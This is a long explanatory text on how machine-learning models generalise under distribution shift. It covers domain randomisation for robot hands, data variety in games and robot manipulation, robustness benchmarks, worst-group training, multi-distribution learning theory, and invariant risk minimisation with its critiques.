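Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error on the real robot. OpenAI automated this step when it trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges only as the policy learns to handle them. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real hand as closely as possible, so every range has zero width. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its range, draws the others from their ranges as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards if the average is above a chosen threshold, and back inwards if the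 average is below a second, lower threshold.

The team first compared automatic with manual randomisation ranges on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A perfect score was 50 turns in a row. They trained two policies for the same time, with the same settings apart from the randomisation. In simulation the policies scored about the same, 42.5 with manual ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 with manual ranges and 13.3 with automatic ones over ten trials.

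This doesn't show that automatic ranges beat well-chosen manual ones. In earlier work, OpenAI had tuned the manual ranges to its hardware, and the resulting policy averaged 18.8 turns. After the team modified the hand, the same policy averaged only 4.0. Nobody retuned the manual ranges for the new comparison. The automatic ranges were broad enough to work without such tuning.

For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves, and the learned policy had to carry them out. The test was a fixed sequence of 43 moves, each turning one face or flipping the whole cube, and was as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

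| Randomisation and training | Average successful moves | Completed half the sequence | Completed the full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras instead of sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% is two trials out of ten. The best policy's ranges were about 1.8 times as wide, on a geometric average, as those of the two-week automatic policy, but it had also trained for much longer and with more computing power. Training totalled roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The network that estimated the cube's position from camera images provides clearer evidence for randomisation. Randomisation raised its error in the cube's orientation from 4.0° to 6.5° in simulation but cut it from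 128.8° to 7.8° in reality.

Akkaya and colleagues thought varied training also helped their policy learn to adapt during a trial, using an internal memory of what had happened earlier. If the training environments are too varied for one fixed way of moving to work in all of them, the policy may learn to identify its environment and adjust. The simulated hand did speed up, from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip of the cube to about 4 seconds for later flips. When the team erased the policy's memory mid-trial, the hand slowed down again and then recovered. A small separate network could predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with more than 80% accuracy. The real hand also kept turning the cube with a rubber glove on or with some fingers tied together. Neither condition was part of its training, but the team didn't measure how often it succeeded.

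### The cost of ranges that are too wide

A policy that has to work on everything from ice to rubber may learn to take short, careful steps on every floor. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares narrow, middle and wide ranges of simulated training conditions for a walking humanoid robot. The robot missed the commanded forward speed by 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with middle ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. Wide ranges generally improved the policy in unfamiliar conditions but made it worse in ordinary ones.

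The best width for the ranges also depends on the task and the learning method. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares policies trained without randomisation and with four increasingly broad levels of it. All three learning algorithms could benefit from randomisation, but broader ranges lowered performance for several pairs of algorithm and task. Wide ranges can also slow learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges, learning took longer with wider ranges, and automatically widening the ranges was faster than using any of the fixed ones.

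OpenAI's best results came from its widest ranges of simulated conditions, which seems to contradict the humanoid result. OpenAI widened the ranges gradually and gave its policy memory, which probably explains much of the difference. A policy with memory can work out how slippery the floor is, so it doesn't have to move as if every floor were slippery.

Current advice is to measure what can be measured and randomise what remains uncertain, but practice varies. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomised fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider ranges, because this was easier to tune. It found no clear benefit from varying the strength of the motor response. *HORIZON* (2026) builds on the idea of gradual widening, and can widen one group of physical conditions at a time so that developers can see which group causes a failure.

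### How many game levels an agent needs

Games make it easier to measure how much variety an agent needs. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates each level at random. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that is different in every level. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps, and then tested them on new levels.

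In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. An earlier study of one of these games, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 levels and some even with 16,000. In many games, beyond a certain number of levels, adding more also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think that easier levels helped the agents learn harder ones.

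In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in older game benchmarks. They always started at the first level and moved to the next each time they completed one. They became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but when the order was random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so Procgen measures how many examples an agent needs to master one broad distribution. It gives little evidence of how an agent would handle a change to the distribution itself, such as mazes larger than any the generator makes. The score also can't show whether an agent has learned the intended goal or another one that happens to earn the same reward.

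### Real rooms and real objects

Simulation doesn't remove the need for real data. *Physical AI* describes experiments in which adding simulated data raised a robot's success rate two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew. Because real data are expensive, it matters whether a developer records more examples in the same room or in new ones.

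*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests how the variety and amount of training data affect a robot's performance in new places with new objects. The researchers recorded people with hand-held grippers doing two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and placing a computer mouse on its mat. They collected up to 120 recordings in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each place. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places, and on different fractions of the recordings from each. They tested the policies in eight new places with new objects.

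The policies improved steadily with the number of places. If the best possible score is 1, the shortfall followed a power law,

$$1 - \text{score} \approx \beta X^{\alpha},$$

where $X$ is the number of training places and $\alpha$ is negative. On such a curve, each doubling of the number of places removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. More recordings from the same places helped at first and then stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 recordings in total, which is 50 per place every time. More places also helped when the total number of recordings stayed the same.

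This is the comparison that was needed in the hospital network example, and more varied data clearly gave better results. For two further tasks, the researchers used 50 recordings from each of 32 places, which four people collected in one afternoon. Average success rates in the eight new places were 85.0% for pouring water, 92.5% for placing the mouse, 87.5% for folding towels and 90.0% for unplugging a charger.

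Each curve has only six points, so extrapolating from it is risky. The researchers predict, for example, that a policy would need training data from 1,191 locations to score 0.99 at placing the mouse, but they have not tested this. Each policy also does only one task.

Training in 32 places was enough for the robots, but a game-playing agent can need 10,000 levels of a simple game. One likely reason is that the robot policies' image network had already trained on a large and varied collection of pictures. Without that earlier training, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The robots also learned from human demonstrations, while the game agents had to discover what to do.

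The company Physical Intelligence tried a similar approach on longer household tasks. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to control wheeled robots with two arms. About 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots, captioned pictures from the web and similar sources.

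To measure the effect of variety, researchers trained versions of a robot model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of different training examples for each. They then tested the versions on putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed in mock homes that were new to the model. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test homes.

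This result depended on the other data sources. Versions trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes. Leaving out the data from other robots also clearly hurt performance. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects missing from the robot data. The full model also worked in three real homes it had never seen, about as well as expected from tests in the mock homes.

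### Robot policies in 2026

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup into a basket. Many current policies score above 90% on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests how they do when conditions change. It has 22 kinds of shift that are in place before an episode begins, such as a different camera position, and 20 that happen during it, such as an object moving while the robot is reaching for it. The benchmark covers 17 policies, tested on eight tasks. These are the average success rates of six of them:

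| Policy | Ordinary conditions | Shift before the episode | Shift during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17 policies, success rates fell by an average of 32 percentage points under shifts before the episode and 26.5 points under shifts during it. Success under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to which policy is more robust. For example, FastWAM has a higher score than π0.5 under ordinary conditions but a lower one under both kinds of shift.

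The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the object's target location moved before the task began, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, the success rate was 6.3% for changes before the task and 60.8% for changes during it. A policy that can handle an unfamiliar scene may therefore still fail to react when a familiar scene changes during the task.

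Some of the failures suggest that policies repeat movements from training. Policies still made the grasping movement after the researchers removed the target object, and moved almost exactly as before when given a meaningless instruction. These are individual observations and don't prove memorisation.

Success rates fell most when shifts were combined, but these results are hard to interpret. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, its success rate under both would have been about 65%, but it was 12.5%. All five policies in this test scored between 9% and 13% under the combination. The test had eight tasks, and these rates are close to one in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

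When the robot paused after a change during the task, success rose by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies but fell by 16 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. Pausing may help partly because some disturbances are temporary. Replaying movements from an undisturbed attempt lowered average success for all five policies.

Extra training on shifted examples also helped, but more with some kinds of shift than others. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of shift, and tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came on tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

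The extra training data included all five kinds of shift, so this result shows that a robot can carry a learned response over to new tasks, but not that it can handle new kinds of shift. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT provide a useful comparison for that question. The version trained on ordinary LIBERO data scored 59.3% under shifts before the episode and 64.3% under shifts during it. The version also trained on shifted examples from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark, scored 59.2% and 63.8%.

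## The case for using the differences between training distributions

Pooling training data discards the record of which domain each example came from. Advocates of domain-aware training think this is the most useful information a developer has. If a pattern is strong in one hospital and weaker in another, it probably has more to do with the hospitals than with the disease, but developers can't see that the pattern's strength varies between hospitals once the data are pooled.

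*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often deliberately remove information about how their training data differ. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes from an older collection written by different people under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which also removed the evidence of which patterns held for every writer. In the paper's main example, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Green is a good clue in both countries, but the change from 80% to 90% suggests that it may fail in a third.

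Three kinds of methods use the domain labels to compare domains. Worst-group training compares the model's error, invariant risk minimisation compares how features relate to the answer, and feature matching compares the features.

### Worst-group training

Let $R_e(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on domain $e$. Worst-group training looks for the model whose highest loss on any training domain is as low as possible:

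$$\min_f \max_{e} R_e(f).$$

Suppose a developer has data from three domains and must choose between two predictors with these error rates:

| Predictor | Domain 1 (60% of the data) | Domain 2 (30%) | Domain 3 (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 30% | 5.4% | 30% |
| B | 8% | 8% | 10% | 8.2% | 10% |

Pooling selects A and worst-group training selects B. If the system will meet the same mix of cases as in training, A makes a third fewer errors than B. But if domain 3 grows to more than about 21% of the cases, and the other two stay in the same proportion to each other, B makes fewer errors. B's error can't exceed 10% in any mixture of the three domains, because it is a weighted average of 8%, 8% and 10%. This bound doesn't extend to a fourth domain, where B might be wrong half the time.

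Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on large neural networks. Each group combined an answer with a suspected shortcut. For the Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group was blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the suspected shortcut was the presence of words such as "never", which often signal a contradiction.

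With standard settings, worst-group training helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two. The networks had memorised almost the whole training set, so their training error was close to zero in every group and the method had nothing left to improve. It worked much better when the researchers stopped training early. These are the test accuracies on the worst group:

| Dataset | Pooling, standard training | Worst-group, standard training | Pooling, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
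|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Among the models whose training was stopped early, worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. A strong penalty on large network weights had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image tasks, but not on MultiNLI. Even with that penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This makes training focus more on small groups.

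These are large gains, but someone had to suspect the shortcut to define the groups, and the test contained the same groups as the training data. In the photo studio example, worst-group training selects shape over screen colour however few pictures come from Studio B, whereas pooling does so only if Studio B supplies a minimum share. But worst-group training doesn't favour shape alone over a mixed rule that uses colour in Studio A and shape in Studio B, because both have the same worst-group error.

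### How much data the worst case requires

The theory of worst-case training over several distributions is called multi-distribution learning. A learner can draw examples from $k$ distributions $D_1,\dots,D_k$ and has a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible rules. It must find a predictor $\hat h$ for which

$$\max_{i}\,\mathrm{err}(\hat h, D_i) \;\le\; \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max_{i}\,\mathrm{err}(h, D_i) + \varepsilon.$$

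Here $\mathrm{err}(h,D_i)$ is the share of examples from $D_i$ that $h$ gets wrong. The first term on the right is the lowest worst-case error of any single rule in the class, and $\varepsilon$ is the excess the developer will accept. The number of examples needed also depends on the class's flexibility, measured by its VC dimension $d$, which is the largest number of inputs to which the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can give every possible combination of yes and no answers.

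Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that a total of about

$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples is enough, leaving out logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that no method can need fewer in general. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound independently. One distribution alone takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so each further distribution adds only about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 440,000 examples. Without adaptive sampling, the best known methods need about $dk/\varepsilon^2$, or 40 million.

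Adaptive sampling means deciding where to collect more data after seeing the results so far. It saves so much because nobody knows beforehand which distributions are hard to learn. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, construct a case that makes this clear. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, and ignoring constant factors, one distribution takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take only 10 each. Data from one distribution are no help with another. A learner with three rounds of data collection can proceed like this:

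1. It draws 10 examples from each of the 100 distributions, which is enough to learn and rule out the 89 easy ones.
2. It draws 100 examples from each of the remaining 11 and learns ten of them.
3. It draws 1,000 examples from the last one.

The total is 3,100 examples. A learner with two rounds has to skip a step and needs about 11,000 examples. A learner that must fix every sample size in advance has to draw 1,000 from each distribution, for a total of 100,000.

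Each round can be slow, since a hospital network may need months to collect and label another batch of X-rays. Haghtalab and colleagues worked out how many rounds are necessary. If some rule in the class makes no errors, a learner with $r$ rounds needs roughly $dk^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, where $c$ lies between 1 and 2. With three rounds, it needs about $(d\sqrt{k}+k)/\varepsilon$, and reaching the minimum number of examples takes about $\log k$ rounds. Their main algorithm for this case trains a predictor on a mixture of the distributions, tests it on each one, and gives more weight in the next round to the distributions where it did badly. The final predictor takes a majority vote of the predictors from all rounds.

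If no rule is perfect, about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds are enough to reach the minimum of $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needed about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this reduces the number of rounds from about 1,800 to 10, before constants and further logarithmic factors. It is still unknown whether far fewer than $\sqrt{k}$ rounds would be enough. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs only $\log_2 k$ rounds when the imperfection comes from a limited rate of random labelling errors, because each round deals with half of the remaining distributions. In its bound, the number of examples needed for learning grows as $d/\varepsilon$, but the number needed to test the predictor on all $k$ distributions still grows as $k/\varepsilon^2$ unless labelling errors are rare.

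Developers who want to deploy one fixed rule may lose most of this saving. The predictor of Zhang and colleagues picks a rule from the class at random each time it answers, so it could give different answers for the same X-ray on two occasions. They proved that if the learner must output a single rule from $\mathcal{H}$, some problems take at least about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

All these guarantees cover the $k$ training distributions and mixtures of them. They place no limit on the error in a new distribution.

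### Invariant predictors

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is an attempt to get beyond the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns an input into features, and the second, $w$, turns the features into an answer. They look for features on which the same $w$ is the best possible choice in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

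If the best $w$ differs between two domains, some feature must relate to the answer differently in them. The constraint excludes such features even when they lower the average loss, which leaves an invariant predictor.

One of their examples has a cause $X_1$, a quantity to predict $Y$ and an effect $X_2$. For a concrete picture, let $X_1$ be rainfall upstream, $Y$ the level of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge in the river:

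$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 at the first training river and 20 at the second. The best linear prediction from both inputs gives rainfall a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and the gauge a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 at the first river, and 0.05 and 0.95 at the second. A rule that uses only rainfall is less accurate, but it gives rainfall a weight of 1 at both rivers, and it is the only useful rule whose weights stay the same. It still works at a third river where the gauge is broken and always shows a million.

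Pooling would give the gauge a large weight, and so would worst-group training. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the solution to worst-group training also minimises some weighted average of the domains' losses, and minimising any such average favours the gauge.

The constraint is hard to compute, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

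$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero in a domain if scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts.

### Matching features across domains

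Feature matching requires the features to have the same distribution in every domain. With $P_e(\Phi)$ for the distribution of the features in domain $e$, and $\mathrm{dist}$ for some measure of the distance between two distributions, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{e<e'} \mathrm{dist}\big(P_e(\Phi),\,P_{e'}(\Phi)\big).$$

A common way to match features across domains is to train a second network to guess the domain from the features, and to adjust the features until it can't. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski note in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that researchers typically use this kind of matching when they already have some data from the new domain.

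The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues shows the appeal of feature matching and its main weakness. Feature matching would remove the kind of information that let a network identify the hospital an image came from. But pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images than in the NIH ones, so features that reveal pneumonia must have different distributions at the two hospitals. Forcing those distributions to match would remove some of the information needed to detect the disease.

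Matching the features separately for each answer, so that $P_e(\Phi\mid y)$ stays the same, solves this problem. The features of pneumonia images then have to match between the two hospitals, but the number of cases can differ. This method fails if the cases themselves differ, for example if one hospital sees mostly severe pneumonia. In the river example, matching would discard rainfall, the one dependable input, because the amount of rain varies more at one river than at the other.

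### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Coloured MNIST to show the difference between IRM and pooling. A model has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

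The design makes it possible to work out which of two simple rules, going by colour or going by digit, each method would select:

| What the method compares | Colour rule | Digit rule | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (pooling) | 15% | 25% | Colour |
| Highest error (worst-group training) | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| Distribution of the feature | About half red in both domains | About half high digits in both domains | Colour, for its lower error |
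| Distribution of the feature for each label | Differs between domains | Same in both | Digit |
| Relation of the feature to the label (IRM) | Right in 80% and 90% of cases | Right in 75% of cases in both | Digit |

Worst-group training fails here because colour is the better clue in every training domain. The task needs a method that reacts to the change from 80% to 90%. These are the published average accuracies over ten runs:

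| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

Using only two training domains, IRM came within about six points of a model given no colour information. But this comparison favours the method because, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the original team chose IRM's settings partly by their accuracy in the test domain, which a developer facing a new domain can't do. With randomly drawn settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than pooling, but the IRMv1 model that looked best on the training domains did worse in the test than a model that always outputs zero.

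In *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a programmer tried to reproduce the experiment. After trying many settings, the programmer got accuracy above 70% in training and 60% in the test, but the result could depend heavily on the random starting point. When the penalty's weight was too high, the network gave the same output for every image and accuracy stayed at 50%.

### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

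IRM may need more training domains than are available. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a setting with some invariant features and $d_e$ features whose relation to the label varies between domains, assuming unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains. If the inputs are linear combinations of the features and the learned model is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, its best solution relies partly on the varying features and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

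Suppose two features, background and lighting, help to tell dogs from cats. For dogs, background averages 1 in domain A and 3 in domain B, while lighting averages 3 in A and 1 in B. The averages for cats are the negatives of these, and the random scatter is the same everywhere. Each feature's relation to the answer changes between the domains, but the sum of the two averages 4 for dogs in both, so it looks invariant. In a new domain, the sum might average −4 for dogs. A third training domain in which both features average 1 for dogs would reveal that the sum varies, because it would average 2 for dogs there. In general, each varying feature gives the model another way to form a false invariant, and each further domain removes one. Photographs have many varying features, but developers often have only a few domains.

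The problem is harder to fix with non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features for inputs near the training domains and behaves like the pooled model everywhere else. Almost no training inputs fall outside the region near the training domains, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently distant domain where the varying features' relationship to the label is reversed, this predictor can be wrong on about 97.5% of inputs. Their theorem shows that the IRMv1 objective does not rule out such a predictor, but not that ordinary training would find it. They add that if the training domains covered the possibilities well enough to exclude it, pooling should do just as well.

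IRM also has difficulty when a model can easily recognise which domain an input comes from. In the photo studio example, a model could predict from colour in Studio A with 95% confidence and from shape in Studio B with 90% confidence. Both confidence levels match its accuracy, so the model satisfies the exact IRM constraint, and it makes fewer errors on average than a model that uses shape alone. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that IRM can beat pooling only when the inputs from different domains overlap substantially. A network can easily tell X-rays from different hospitals apart, so they may not overlap enough.

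Kamath and colleagues raised a different objection, which concerns the gap between IRM and its practical version. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, digit and colour. In one version, the digit is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, and the colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the training domains and 90% in the test. They calculated the exact solution for each method, so chance and imperfect training played no part. The figures are squared-error losses:

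| Method | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, simplified constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The simplified constraint, which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows, did worse than pooling. It requires only that multiplying all outputs by the same number would not help. A predictor can satisfy it while being overconfident when colour and digit agree and underconfident when they disagree. Adding training domains doesn't help as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. But all three methods gave the same yes-or-no answers and differed only in confidence. With real images and the original network, IRMv1 and pooling performed about equally in this version of the task.

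Limited data cause further problems. Kamath and colleagues started with three training domains in which the simplified constraint finds the digit rule, then changed the error rates by up to half a percentage point, as random sampling might. No useful predictor was then exactly invariant, and the only solution left was to always output zero. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 approximates IRM poorly when each domain has too little data, even if there are enough domains. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM's performance can also drop dramatically when the shortcut is very strongly correlated with the label.

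### Replies to the objections

Defenders of IRM can answer that the number of domains required depends on how the domains differ. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a result for the linear case in which the number of domains required grows with the number of inputs. They called it pessimistic, because two or three domains were enough in their experiments. The analysis by Kamath and colleagues partly supports this defence. If the domains vary according to a sufficiently smooth formula, and there are finitely many possible inputs and answers, almost any two domains are enough for the full constraint to identify every invariant predictor. Coloured MNIST meets these conditions, since only one number changes between its domains. Hospitals differ in many ways, and nobody knows whether such a formula describes their differences.

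Even then, IRM can choose badly between two invariant predictors. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor does better in all the training domains, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

Some researchers have kept the goal but changed the constraint. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* requires invariance only approximately, to allow for sampling noise, and derives how many examples this takes. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses the condition, requiring the model's average output for each label to be the same in every domain, which is close to matching features label by label. On one version of Coloured MNIST, its best variant had a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the best IRMv1 variant, 0.73 for pooling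 and 0.24 for an ideal model. On another version the advantage was small, 0.64 against 0.69, and a model that gives each label a 50% chance for every image also gets 0.69.

Later work has changed the form of the penalty. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, showed that the IRM penalty is a version of total variation, a measure of how much a quantity changes, and proposed a different version that suits a wider range of loss functions. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends this work. It also describes ZIN, an earlier method for developers who have no domain labels, which uses additional information about each example to learn how to divide the data into domains while also learning the invariant features. Better penalties may make training more stable, but the training domains must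 still differ in the right ways.

Whether a task needs invariance may depend on where its labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that pooling may work well when people produce the labels by looking at the same input as the model, as when they name objects in photographs. The relation between input and label is then much the same everywhere. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. This would explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found pooling hard to beat on common image benchmarks, and domain labels could still be useful for other tasks.

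### What a guarantee for new domains requires

A guarantee for new domains needs some assumption that connects them to the training domains. IRM assumes that the same features stay reliable everywhere. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume instead that the training domains and the new one are random draws from the same population of domains. With $n$ training domains, $m$ examples from each and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$

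$$L_{\text{new}}(f) \le L_{\text{train}}(f) + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on a new domain, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the training data, and the two $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how easily the class of models can fit random noise. The last term depends only on the number of domains, so more examples from the same hospitals can't reduce it. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 1.29 with ten domains, 0.41 with 100, and 0.13 with 1,000. The guarantee is uninformative with ten domains because no loss can exceed 1.

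Li and colleagues take their result as an argument for pooling the data and using a simpler or more strongly regularised model. They think anyone who claims to have a better method should either prove a faster rate of improvement or justify stronger assumptions about how the data arise. They still use the domain labels to decide how simple the model should be, by leaving out one domain at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. Developers can't run this test if they discard the labels when they pool the data.

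## The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs and planning the response

Broad training and domain-aware training both aim to make a model right more often in new conditions, but it will still sometimes be wrong. Advocates of detection and response focus on those cases. In a 2026 research agenda, Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that systems should recognise when they are unsure or in an unfamiliar situation and then act cautiously, for example by asking a person for help.

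### Why training can't settle every case

Plaut thinks it is impossible to train a system with a general task on every situation it could meet, because there are too many situations and the world keeps changing. A delivery robot trained in 2015 could not have learned about rental scooters lying across the pavement, because hardly any existed. This argument shows that some shift is inevitable, but not how often it will happen or how much harm it will do.

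Another alternative is to accept unfamiliar situations and train the system to handle them correctly. Plaut objects that the training data sometimes don't determine what is correct. In his example, a robot that learned to make coffee on tables with only mugs and ingredients later finds a vase on the table. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even good, and everything the robot has learned is consistent with all three. Adding recordings from a thousand more kitchens with clear tables, or comparing the kitchens, would not help because none of them has a vase.

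Plaut concedes that a developer could add vases to the training data. An advocate of broad data could also argue that a robot whose model learned from web text has plenty of evidence that people dislike broken vases. That is a good answer for vases in general, but the robot may need to know about this particular vase. It could be cracked and about to be thrown away, or it could be a present from the owner's grandmother, and only someone in that household knows which. The ambiguity argument is therefore strongest where the right action depends on the facts or wishes of particular people, and weak where a general rule is good enough.

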